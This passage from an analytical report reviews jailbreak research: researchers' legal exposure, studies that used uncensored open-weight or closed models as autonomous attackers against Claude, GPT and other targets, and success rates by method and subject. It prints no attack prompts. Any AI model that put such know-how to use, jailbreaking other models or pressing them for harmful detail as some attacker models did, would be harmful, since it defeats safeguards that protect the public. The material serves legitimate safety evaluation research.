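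The AI Act is binding and requires developers of the riskiest models to do adversarial testing. The promise not to retaliate comes from the code, and companies that don't sign the code have to show that they comply with the Act in some other way. If a signatory suspended an accepted evaluator, the Commission could consider that when judging whether the company was complying with the Act, but the code gives the evaluator no obvious way to enforce the promise herself.

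The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act on 2 August 2026. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had sent its first requests for information that week, after several security incidents at large AI companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates the requests to 24 August, which fits Euractiv's report better than the 29 August date in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The code's terms for outside evaluators fall under the last two topics, so the Commission may have asked about them, but none of these accounts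 mentions retaliation against researchers.

The requests are an early step, before any formal proceedings. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. The Commission had not named the companies, and the requests did not establish that any of them had broken the law.

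### Safe harbour statements from industry

A company can also publish its own promise to protect researchers, and bug bounty platforms supply standard wording. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* describes such a statement as an organisation's declaration that good-faith security research is authorised and "protected from legal action by them". The promise covers only legal action by that organisation. HackerOne's general statement, on its help page *Safe Harbor*, excludes research for extortion and refers disagreements about good faith to common practice among security researchers. That gives Ruth a better argument than she would have under terms that let the company alone decide.

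In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a separate Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for people who test AI systems. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on the Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's earlier statement. It also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour and outputs, so it partly closes the gap that left Ruth unsure whether a racist job advertisement was a security flaw.

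If OpenAI adopted the AI statement, it would authorise Ruth's testing and promise not to sue her. The authorisation would also help her defend against a CFAA claim, which depends on a lack of authorisation. However, HackerOne describes the protection as legal, so OpenAI could probably still close her account.

Daniel would gain the same protection against OpenAI. Even if Anthropic also adopted the statement, it would be of doubtful use to him, for the same reason that Anthropic's promise under the EU code is.

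| Instrument | Force | Ruth, who attacks ChatGPT to test it | Daniel, who uses Claude to write attacks on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the provider | Law | Exposed to a claim by OpenAI | Exposed to claims by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| CFAA | Law | A civil claim is possible | Civil claims are possible |
| 2022 charging policy | Instruction to federal prosecutors | Probably protects her | Probably protects him |
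| Section 1201 | Law; the Copyright Office's reading does not bind courts | Probably no violation | Probably no violation |
| EU code | Voluntary commitment under a binding Act | Protects her if OpenAI accepts her as an evaluator | Same protection from OpenAI; from Anthropic only if he is testing Claude |
| HackerOne's AI statement | Voluntary promise | Protects her if OpenAI adopts it | Same protection from OpenAI; doubtful from Anthropic |

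Anthropic would probably recover little in court from its claim against Daniel, because he paid for the text that Claude wrote and any harm from it fell on OpenAI. Closing his account would be much cheaper, and neither the charging policy nor the copyright ruling affects Anthropic's power to do that.

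## Two studies that used uncensored open attackers

A researcher who runs the attacker model on her own machine can't lose an account with its developer, though she still needs access to the target and often to a judge. Panfilov and colleagues worked this way, writing their attacks with 22 open-weight models whose refusals they had removed. Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin did the same in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), using uncensored models from Alibaba's Qwen family to attack three of Anthropic's models.

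### Why both teams chose uncensored attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used uncensored attackers because they expected models with safety training to refuse. Franco used an uncensored attacker in every case "so that attacker refusals never confounded the measurement".

When the attacker model refuses to write a jailbreak, the attempt is counted as a failed attack, which makes the target look safer than it is. Suppose a team tests 1,000 harmful requests and the attacker refuses 300 of them. If the target complies with 10% of the other 700, the team counts 70 successes and reports a success rate of 7%. The 300 refused requests are also unlikely to be a random sample. If the attacker refuses requests about malware and child abuse, the target will look safest on those subjects.

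Franco's "never" goes further than his evidence, because he doesn't report how often the altered Qwen models declined a task or weakened a prompt. But an ordinary closed model would probably have done so far more often.

Neither study mentions usage policies or account bans as a reason for choosing an open attacker. This is weak evidence against the idea that provider rules push researchers toward open models, since a methods section usually gives only one sufficient reason. Franco's description of his work as "not affiliated with, authorised by, or endorsed by Anthropic" is more informative, because Anthropic's policy forbids jailbreaking its products without prior authorisation. He may have meant only that Anthropic had not approved the publication. If he also had no permission to test, he broke the policy many thousands of times, and a laboratory willing to do that is unlikely to have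 avoided Claude as an attacker because of another clause in the same policy.

Franco does not mention any warning or suspension. He accessed the Claude models through a hosted gateway, a service that passes requests on to several companies' models, so Anthropic may have seen the gateway's account rather than his.

### What a weaker attacker costs

Researchers who use an open attacker give up some attack strength if the best closed models are more capable, and Panfilov and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with each attacker facing about 27 targets on average. They used four attack methods that imitate human red teamers, including PAIR, on 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. These figures come from the February 2026 revision, which they published at the machine learning conference ICLR. The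 first version, from May 2025, covered about 100 fewer pairs.

More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues call attacking a more capable target a weak-to-strong problem. If a weak tester finds no flaws, the model may be safe or the tester may be too weak to find them.

They measure ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. If the attacker answers a share $s_a$ of the questions correctly and the target a share $s_t$, the capability gap is

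$$\delta = \ln\frac{s_a}{1-s_a} - \ln\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

The fraction inside each logarithm is the odds of a right answer, so a score of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1. The gap is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the target scores higher. For each target, the fitted curve is a straight line between the gap and the attack success rate, with the rate also converted to odds:

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = k\,\delta + b$$

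The slope $k$ describes how much a more capable attacker helps against this target. The intercept $b$ gives the log odds of success for an attacker exactly as capable as the target, so it partly reflects how well the target's safety training works. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages.

Suppose a target scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, with $k = 1.5$ and $b = 0$. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real values vary by target.

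| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate | Requests broken, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.81 | 77% | 39 |
| 80% | 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 65% | −0.77 | 24% | 12 |
| 50% | −1.39 | 11% | 6 |

A team with the 65% attacker would find about half as many weaknesses in the same target as a team with the 80% attacker, and its readers might wrongly conclude that the target was twice as safe.

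The leading open-weight models trail the closed ones, so an academic who tests the newest closed model with an open attacker will usually have an attacker less capable than the target (a negative gap). Her success rate is then a lower bound, because someone with a better attacker, perhaps a closed model that its provider had stopped from refusing, could succeed more often.

But Panfilov and colleagues didn't run any closed attackers, so this last step is an extrapolation. The curve describes models that no longer refuse. A closed attacker would fit the curve only if its provider had lifted the refusals. Otherwise, its test score would overstate its usefulness.

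MMLU-Pro also becomes a poor measure as scores approach 100%. Because the gap uses odds, going from 90% to 95% counts for about as much as going from 65% to 80%, so a few badly worded questions could noticeably shift the predicted success rate. A test of academic knowledge is also only a proxy for skill at persuading a chatbot. The team found that attack success correlates with high scores on the test's social science sections, which would make sense if understanding people helps an attacker. They conclude that providers should measure how persuasive and manipulative their own models are, because those abilities could make them better attackers.

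Human testers face the same problem, since their ability stays roughly fixed while the targets improve. The paper predicts that they will become less effective against future models. It also warns that each stronger open model raises the risk for systems already in use, because anyone can use it to attack them. For an academic red team, the same trend makes open attackers more useful each year.

### Three Claude models and 7,826 requests

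Franco's benchmark contains 7,826 harmful requests, which he calls intents, compared with HarmBench's 50. Franco's requests fall into ten categories, ranging from insults and copyright to malware and child exploitation. The categories have 55 subcategories, which contain between 28 and 599 requests each.

He used PAIR and three other families of attack. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) develops several drafts in parallel and drops the weak ones. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) has the attacker reword a request once, using human persuasion techniques, without seeing any reply. H4RM3L disguises a request with methods such as ciphers and role-play templates, which it never adapts.

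The fixed disguises almost never worked. Franco applied six of them to every request, making 46,956 attempts against each model, and confirmed 80 successes against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 against Claude Fable 5. The other three families, in which an attacker model writes the attacks, produced 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 97% of those of Fable 5. A team without an attacker model might have concluded that both models were almost impossible to jailbreak.

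Franco completed only the TAP and PAP attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. He abandoned PAIR because of the cost and never started H4RM3L. His three-way comparison therefore uses only TAP and PAP, which he completed on all three models.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Qwen3-32B, uncensored | Qwen3-32B, uncensored | Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored |
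| Model that steered the TAP search | Qwen3.7 Max | Qwen3.7 Max | The attacker itself |
| TAP successes | 667 (8.52%) | 393 (5.02%) | 685 (8.75%) |
| PAP successes | 235 (3.00%) | 33 (0.42%) | 597 (7.63%) |
| Both methods together | 902 (5.76%) | 426 (2.72%) | 1,282 (8.19%) |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

An attempt here means one full run of a method on one request, however many prompts that run sends. The separate rates for TAP and PAP are shares of the 7,826 requests. The combined rates are shares of 15,652 attempts, two for each request, so a request that both methods jailbroke counts as two successes.

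The rates are far below those in older papers such as PAIR's, though the attackers are modern. This is roughly what the capability curve predicts, since Franco used models small enough to run locally to attack some of the best closed models. But his figures can't test the curve, because the two studies use different requests, judges and numbers of tries.

Under TAP, most successes came in the first of three steps, which accounted for 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1 and 247 of 477 against Fable 5. Neither total matches the table. The 477 is 6.1% of the 7,826 requests, the rate AI4I had announced for Fable 5 in June, so it is probably left over from an earlier version. The pattern is clear enough either way, and it suggests that a long search adds little and the quality of the attacker's first draft matters a great deal. This makes the choice of attacker more important.

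The three models also had different weak points. Opus 4.8 was most vulnerable on technical subjects, with a 26.7% rate on phishing and ransomware. Fable 5.1's worst result was 45.6%, on psychological manipulation. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three overall but the worst on misinformation, at 21.7%.

One of the 55 subcategories covers requests for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are what an attacker model writes. Franco's text gives no separate success rate for it, but his counts set an upper limit. In the whole cybersecurity category, which has about 725 requests, he confirmed four successes against Fable 5 with TAP and PAP, and three of them concerned phishing or ransomware. PAIR, which he ran against Fable 5 on only part of the benchmark, added two more in that category, on subjects he doesn't specify. So he confirmed at most three cases in which an uncensored Qwen model got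 Fable 5 to help with jailbreaks. The benchmark requests include no research context, and the outcome could differ if a provider approved the work, but these results suggest that trying to persuade Fable 5 to act as an attacker is unlikely to work.

### How the new attacker weakens the comparison

Franco ran the first round against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with one attacker and later tested Fable 5.1 with another. He writes that the swap was "forced by the first attacker no longer being the strongest available". The 8.19% success rate against Fable 5.1 therefore reflects both a different target and a newer, presumably better attacker. According to the findings of Panfilov and colleagues, a better attacker raises the success rate even if the target is no weaker.

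He acknowledges the problem and gives three reasons to think the attacker doesn't explain the whole gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but each is weaker than it looks.

He argues first that a stronger attacker should help about equally with every method, whereas he found a gap of sixteenfold for PAP and "exactly zero" for TAP once he counted only attempts that drew a reply. But in his tables, TAP succeeded on 12.07% of answered attempts for Fable 5.1 and 9.74% for Fable 5, a modest gap but not zero. The tables also show an eighteenfold gap for PAP, or fourteenfold among answered attempts. His premise is also doubtful because PAP gives the attacker one chance to write something persuasive, while TAP lets it try several drafts and learn from the replies. A better writer could easily gain more with PAP.

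His second reason is that a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer, yet success on child-safety requests under TAP fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. That is good evidence that Fable 5.1 really improved on those requests, but it doesn't show that the new model got worse on other requests. The steering model, which scores the replies and decides which drafts to develop, also changed between the rounds, but only in the TAP runs. It was Qwen3.7 Max in the first round and the attacker itself in the Fable 5.1 round.

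That second change could have hidden successes against Fable 5.1. Only replies that the steering model flags go on to the final judges, which confirmed 93.8% of flagged replies in the Fable 5.1 round and 59.9% in the Fable 5 round. The new steering model was therefore probably more cautious and may have missed some real jailbreaks. If so, it lowered Fable 5.1's TAP rate while the new attacker raised it, and the published data can't separate the two effects.

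Third, Franco notes that the two attackers are similar in ancestry and size, at 32 and 27 billion parameters. But size is a poor guide to ability across model generations, and he replaced the older model because a smaller, newer one was more capable.

The capability curve gives a rough idea of how much of each gap the change of attacker could explain. If the slope is 1.5, as in the invented example, and the new attacker scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, the old attacker would need to have scored about 73% to account for the whole TAP gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which is plausible. It would need to have scored about 36% to account for the whole PAP gap, which is hard to believe. A steeper slope would shrink the required difference in scores, and one-shot persuasion may well have a steeper slope than general ability predicts. Still, Fable 5.1 seems likely to be easier to persuade than Fable 5,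 while the difference under TAP could be entirely due to the attacker.

Franco similarly treats the direction of the gap as defensible and its size as uncertain, and says that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter. That would help, but Anthropic has changed Fable 5's filters since June, so a rerun would test a different service under the same name. Franco could avoid this problem by running the old attacker, a downloadable file that hasn't changed, against Fable 5.1.

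The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more reliable because both were tested with the same attacker, steering model and judges.

### Attempts that drew no reply

Fable 5 returned an empty reply, which can't be harmful, to 43.9% of the attempts, so Franco recalculated the rates using only the attempts that each model answered. For TAP, the rates were then nearly equal, at 10.13% for Opus 4.8 and 9.74% for Fable 5. He concludes that Fable 5's advantage against a searching attacker comes mostly from declining more often. For PAP, the gap remained, at 3.07% for Opus 4.8 and 0.69% for Fable 5.

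This correction is flawed because each model answered a different set of prompts. Fable 5 may have answered only the milder ones, in which case comparing rates among answered prompts sets its results on easy requests against another model's results on a mixture. It would be fairer to compare all three models only on the attempts they all answered, and Franco appears to have the records to do this.

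The empty replies may not be the model's own refusals either. Fable 5 runs behind separate filters, and a blocked API request can come back without any text. Franco writes that his study does not model output filters, but Anthropic's filters apply to anyone who uses Fable 5 through its normal API. If the gateway passed those blocks along as empty replies, the 43.9% partly measures the filters. The results by subject also suggest that the filters played a part. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8 and on 0.6% against Fable 5, whose filters for that subject are especially broad. Misinformation, where Fable 5 did worst, is outside the filters' published scope.

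A separate test found Fable 5 strong in the areas that the filters cover. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held against every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This fits Franco's results, because hundreds of isolated jailbreaks can succeed on subjects such as misinformation even if no single one works across the most dangerous subjects.

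Users who want to know how often the complete service gives harmful answers should use the uncorrected rates, since it doesn't matter to them whether the model or a filter stopped the attack. Researchers comparing attackers need to know which one stopped it. If a filter blocks all malware requests, every attacker will have a success rate of zero on them, so good attackers will look as poor as bad ones.

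### Five judges, several of them closed

Franco's attacker was open, but closed models helped judge whether its jailbreaks succeeded. He sent each flagged reply to five judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. At least the first three are closed. He counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful. The study therefore depended on other companies' accounts and terms, even though the attacker did not.

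The judges did not agree very closely. Of 6,840 replies, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful and Gemini only 20.0%. Because Gemini so rarely voted "harmful", four votes out of five usually meant that all the other judges agreed. Franco describes Gemini as the strictest judge. A similar pattern would appear if a judge refused to assess some replies and the software recorded each refusal as a vote of "not harmful". This is a risk with any closed judge that reads large amounts of harmful text.

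The number of votes required also affects the ranking:

| Votes needed, out of 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model on every row. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap places between the two-vote and three-vote rules, so their order depends on the judging rule as well as on the attacker. The claim that the newest model is the least robust is therefore much less certain than the claim that Fable 5 is the most robust of the three. Requiring unanimity instead of four votes cuts Opus 4.8's rate to about a quarter and Fable 5.1's only to half, although Franco writes that unanimity reduces every model's rate by a similar factor.

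Changing only the panel of judges lowered the study's counts of harmful replies. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026) summarises an earlier version, published on 15 June, that used three judges. In that version, the best attack succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5, and the campaign produced 1,620 confirmed harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. With the new panel, those totals fell to 1,315 and 620. One of the original judges had voted yes on 99–100% of the replies it saw, so under the majority rule a reply needed a yes from only one of the other two to count as harmful.

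People have not checked the new verdicts at scale. Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's replies that all five judges had called harmful, and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning. Most of those still went on to supply the harmful material, so a judge that read only the first lines would misclassify them. One reply condemned emotional abuse and then listed the tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts such replies as jailbreaks, which seems right when a reply gives a complete method, but less clearly so for a list of warning signs, which a victim of abuse might also have asked for.

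### Cost, fixed versions, fine-tuning and privacy

Researchers have reasons to use an open attacker besides avoiding refusals, and some of these would remain even if every provider allowed red teaming and turned off its safeguards.

Franco configured PAIR to send up to 96 prompts per request, so a complete run over his benchmark could need about 750,000 drafts from the attacker. A team with a closed attacker would pay for each draft, and the price rises as the conversation history grows. Even with a local attacker, Franco ran out of credits for the targets and dropped PAIR against Fable 5.1. His judges were cheap by comparison, because five models reading 6,840 replies makes about 34,000 calls. It was therefore sensible to pay for the judges and run the attacker locally. The local model still needs graphics processors, and a group that has none might find a closed attacker cheaper for a small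 study.

Open weights also stay fixed, so others can repeat the attack side of an experiment years later. Franco gave up some of this benefit when he switched attackers, but he can still correct the mistake. He might not be able to if the first attacker had been a closed model that its owner had since withdrawn.

Fine-tuning is the clearest legal and practical advantage of open models. Panfilov and colleagues could unlock 22 models only because they had the weights. A team can also train an attacker on its own successful jailbreaks. Franco's campaigns produced more than 3,000 confirmed jailbreaks, most of them written by Qwen models, and a team would not need Alibaba's permission to train a Qwen3 attacker on such prompts. But it would have to leave Claude's replies out of the training data, because Anthropic forbids training on Claude's outputs without authorisation, whoever wrote the prompts.

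A local attacker keeps its failed ideas and reasoning off other companies' servers. That privacy may matter to a laboratory that works on unpublished attacks, or on subjects such as child exploitation, where stored text could itself cause trouble. It doesn't cover attacks sent to a closed model. Anthropic received every prompt that Franco's attackers sent to Claude, the gateway handled those prompts on the way, and the makers of the closed judges received the replies that looked most harmful. Franco doesn't mention privacy as a reason for his choice. A team that wanted it would have to run the judges locally too, and would still have to send its finished attacks to the owner of any closed target.

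## Studies that used closed models as attackers

Franco and the Panfilov team avoided using closed models as attackers. Other researchers have used them this way and published the results, in one case in *Nature Communications*, so the providers' rules and safeguards evidently don't stop everyone. It is harder to tell how much trouble these researchers had, because they hardly discuss it.

### GPT-3.5 as the attacker in 2026

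Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether a model's resistance to jailbreaks survives an ordinary change of instructions. By "operational state" they mean the condition that earlier instructions have put a model in, such as acting as a philosophy tutor. They generated each attack once, against the model with no special instructions, and then sent the same text to that model under five system prompts, each describing a different personality. For PAIR, one of their three attack methods, they used gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 as the attacker model. This November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was nearly three years old when their paper appeared.

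PAIR's attacker model performed poorly. The team tested PAIR against seven small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the answers, and only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as a jailbreak. With no special instructions, PAIR succeeded on none of the 50 requests against two of the Llama models, on two requests against each of two other models, and on 18 against Vicuna, the easiest target. The personality prompts changed these rates by at most 14 percentage points. With another attack method, which reads the probabilities that the target assigns to its next words, the largest change was 56 points. The changes may have been smaller with PAIR partly because its attacker was weak, since a success rate of zero can't fall.

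In describing their set-up, Park and colleagues don't explain why they chose GPT-3.5 or report how often it refused to write an attack. If it refused often, some of PAIR's zeros reflect its refusals more than the targets' resistance.

The team apparently ran the open target models itself, since it also analysed their internal calculations. The study therefore probably stayed within OpenAI's rules, and it offers little evidence about researchers using one company's model to attack another's.

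### Open attackers and closed targets

In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI only as targets. Their attacker was Mixtral or, in one comparison, Vicuna, both of which they ran themselves from downloaded weights. In their method, JSB, a separate evaluation model scores each of the target's replies on several qualities, such as how specific and complete it is, and the attacker uses those scores to revise its next prompt.

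With ten prompts per request, JSB succeeded on 78 of 100 requests against GPT-4.1 mini, 66 against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 19 against Claude Haiku 5.5. All three are lightweight models, as the team acknowledges, so the flagship models might be harder to break. Still, Mixtral, which the PAIR paper had already used as an attacker, was enough to break two of the three closed models on most requests. A team that gets these results with Mixtral has little reason to ask a provider for permission to use a closed model as the attacker.

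The PAIR results that Tan and colleagues and Park and colleagues published in 2026 are hard to compare directly. Both teams ran PAIR against Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with requests from AdvBench. Tan and colleagues used Mixtral as the attacker and report success on 57% and 66% of 100 requests, respectively. Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and report 8% and 4% of 50. But the teams used different judges and different selections of requests, and Park and colleagues also replayed finished prompts to a target set to answer the same way every time. In 2023, Chao and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the same two attackers when they held everything else constant. Their target was easier to jailbreak, but the result gives some reason to think that much of the difference between the 2026 papers is not due to the attacker.

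The choice of open attacker can also matter a great deal. Against Qwen2.5-7B, replacing Mixtral with Vicuna cut PAIR's success rate from 57% to 37%. It cut the rate for TAP, the branching method Franco also used, from 76% to 32%, and the rate for JSB by only eight points.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* names one model that helped write its attacks, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only because of a mistake. MLCommons doesn't let a model that wrote attacks also serve as a target, since the attacks may work unusually well on it, but it discovered after running the tests that Qwen had done both. Dropping the affected attack, one of eleven, could lower Qwen's rate of harmful answers by at most a tenth of the gap between that rate and 100%. For example, a rate of 30% could fall by at most 7 points.

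MLCommons keeps the rest of its attack set secret so that developers can't train against it, and outsiders therefore can't tell whether a closed model wrote any of the prompts. The list of targets doesn't help, because MLCommons left out all closed models for two other reasons. It can control who stores its prompts when it tests open models, and the terms of closed services "may prohibit adversarial testing". MLCommons doesn't say that any provider forbade the tests or refused a request.

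This is better evidence that terms of service affect research design than the two studies with uncensored attackers provide, since the team names the terms as a reason. As with MasterKey and Baidu's chatbot, though, the model left out was a target rather than an attacker. Storage would also count against a closed attacker, because if Claude wrote MLCommons's secret prompts, Anthropic would hold copies of prompts that may later be used to test its own models.

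### Closed and open attackers in one experiment

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. It examines whether a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a hidden draft before it answers, could plan and carry out a jailbreak by itself, given only one set of instructions at the start.

The researchers used four attackers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 3 Mini are closed, while DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are open-weight. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets for each of 70 harmful requests, sending 6,300 messages in total. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with something harmless and build up. Three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5. The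 researchers counted a jailbreak only at a score of 5, which they reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

| Attacker | Kind | Requests that reached the maximum score, out of 70 | Average harm score | Refusals from targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 63 (90%) | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Closed | 61 (87.14%) | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 50 (71.43%) | 1.70 | 801 |
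| Qwen3 235B | Open-weight | 9 (12.86%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

On average, the closed attackers succeeded on about 56 requests and the open ones on 36, but that gap comes entirely from Qwen3, which succeeded on 54 fewer requests than DeepSeek-R1, the other open model. DeepSeek-R1 beat the best closed attacker, Grok 3 Mini, by two requests, which is well within the margin of error. The preprint of the same title, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), gives confidence intervals of roughly 81–95% for DeepSeek-R1 and 77–93% for Grok 3 Mini.

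Qwen3 mostly failed because it kept telling the target its plans, despite instructions not to. It also lost track of its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak. Franco's Qwen attackers were uncensored and this one was not, so an uncensored Qwen3 might have done better. The experiment compares closed models with open models that still had their safety training, so it doesn't show whether closed models are better attackers than uncensored open ones.

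The success rates and their confidence intervals fit a count out of 70, so a request apparently counted as broken if an attacker got the maximum score from any one of the nine targets. DeepSeek-V3, the weakest target, gave a maximum-score answer to 63 of the 70 requests, so an attacker could score highly mainly by beating that model. Claude 4 Sonnet gave such answers to only two requests across all four attackers, too few to show whether closed attackers are better against a target that hard.

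The headline figure of 97.14% is broader still, because it counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target succeeded on it. The rate is much lower when counted by individual replies, as MLCommons would do it. Even for cybercrime, the subject with the most successes, only 7.89% of the targets' replies reached the maximum score. That count understates the attackers' success, since the early turns of a conversation are often harmless by design. The conversations clearly made a difference, because when the team put the 70 requests to the targets directly, the worst result was three maximum scores, from DeepSeek-V3.

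Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge. Grok 3 was a target and a judge, and it also drafted the 70 requests, which the team checked by hand. MLCommons's rule against overlap would have excluded Gemini as a target. The overall figures don't show whether these overlapping roles favoured the closed attackers, but a judge from outside the experiment would have removed the doubt.

The attackers also behaved differently once a target began to comply, and the differences didn't depend on whether the attacker was open or closed. DeepSeek-R1, the open model with the best success rate, often withdrew from the conversation once it recognised that the jailbreak had worked, citing ethical or safety concerns. Gemini tended to thank the target and stop asking. Grok 3 Mini, a closed model, kept asking for more detail, which is why it has the highest average harm score. According to the team,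 Gemini's early withdrawal typically kept the harm score from reaching the maximum, so Gemini may have had fewer successes as a result.

Refusals therefore aren't limited to closed attackers. Kritz and colleagues (2025), whom Hagendorff and colleagues cite, report that closed models with refusal training can also be made to act as attackers.

### What the researchers report about permission

Almost none of these papers answers the questions that would show whether providers' rules got in the way.

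| Study | Models that wrote attacks | Closed targets | What the researchers report about providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (closed), for one of three methods | None | Nothing in the ethics section about permission or notice |
| Tan and colleagues | Mixtral and Vicuna (open) | Three | Ethics section stresses responsible disclosure in general, without mentioning permission or notice |
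| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Qwen2.5-7B (open); others secret | None | 14 days' notice to the developers of the targets; none of the licences prevented publication |
| Hagendorff and colleagues, preprint | Two closed, two open | Five | Nothing in the main text about permission, blocked requests, account action or notice |

Park and colleagues focus their ethics section on misuse. They point out that they used existing attacks and previously published requests, and released nothing that would help an attacker. This reasonably answers the worry that a paper might help criminals, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI had agreed to the use of its model.

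The Hagendorff preprint doesn't say whether the team had Google's permission. The omission matters more here because Google's ban on helping people get around safety filters was already in force. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote thousands of messages meant to get past the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others, and of Gemini itself. The team may have had permission, relied on an exception that Google may make for scientific work, or not considered the question.

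If a paper does not mention refusals or suspensions, there could have been none, or the researchers could have thought a few blocked requests were not worth including. Researchers also have an incentive to say nothing. If they write that they had no permission, they document their own breach of contract, and if they describe how a provider's filter failed to stop them, they may draw attention to their accounts. Franco's statement that Anthropic had not authorised his work is unusual, though the MasterKey paper shows that researchers sometimes mention account trouble when it changes an experiment.

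Any trouble the Hagendorff team had with Google and xAI apparently did not stop it from completing 6,300 messages with each closed attacker. If either company detected the work, it either tolerated it or acted too late to affect it. The experiment took place in 2025, before Anthropic introduced much broader filters with Fable 5, and might end differently with a 2026 model.

Two published studies show that the rules don't always prevent this research. A study can appear in a prominent journal even if a closed model wrote part of its attacks and a literal reading of the provider's policy seems to forbid that. Two studies can't show how common it is to use closed models as attackers, let alone how many teams tried one and gave up.

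### Why researchers chose old or small closed models

None of the closed attackers in these studies was its company's strongest model. GPT-3.5 was long out of date by 2026, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini were the lighter versions in their families. Researchers may have chosen these models because they refuse less often than the flagships. If that were common, providers' safeguards would be weakening researchers' attacks even in studies that use closed models.

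Neither study confirms this. Habit is at least as likely to explain the use of GPT-3.5, which was one of the three attackers in the original PAIR paper. Tan and colleagues used the other two, Mixtral and Vicuna. People who run a standard attack as one method among several have good reason to copy an earlier set-up, and they can use GPT-3.5 without a graphics processor of their own. Low refusal is an odd reason to pick it over an open model, since Chao's team suspected in 2023 that its safety training made it a weaker attacker. It may still refuse less than newer closed models, but neither 2026 paper tests that.

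Price could also explain the choice of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini, given the number of messages. The preprint's method section lists the four attackers without explaining the choice. The team used OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet as targets, but no model from either company as an attacker. As a small reasoning model, o4-mini would have fitted the design. It may have refused in the team's extensive pretesting, or the team may have wanted four attackers from four companies.

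In the published version of their study, Hagendorff and colleagues added an open model, DeepSeek-V3, as a fifth attacker to test whether a model without a reasoning step could do as well as the others. It is the only attacker they say they chose for its low refusal rate, which they attributed to weak safety training. On ten randomly chosen requests, it produced only four maximum-score replies out of 900, which they take as evidence that reasoning is essential.

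That conclusion is a little too strong, because Qwen3 reasons and had a lower average harm score than DeepSeek-V3 (0.55 against 0.89), though these scores cover the full set of 70 requests. The test does suggest that a model that rarely refuses can still be a bad attacker. A researcher who picks an old closed model because it complies may end up with results like Park's, in which PAIR rarely succeeds and the target looks safe.

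Researchers could settle the matter inexpensively by running the same attack loop on the same requests with an old closed model, a current one and an uncensored open one, and publishing how often each declined to write a prompt. Any of these teams could have counted the refusals in its API responses.
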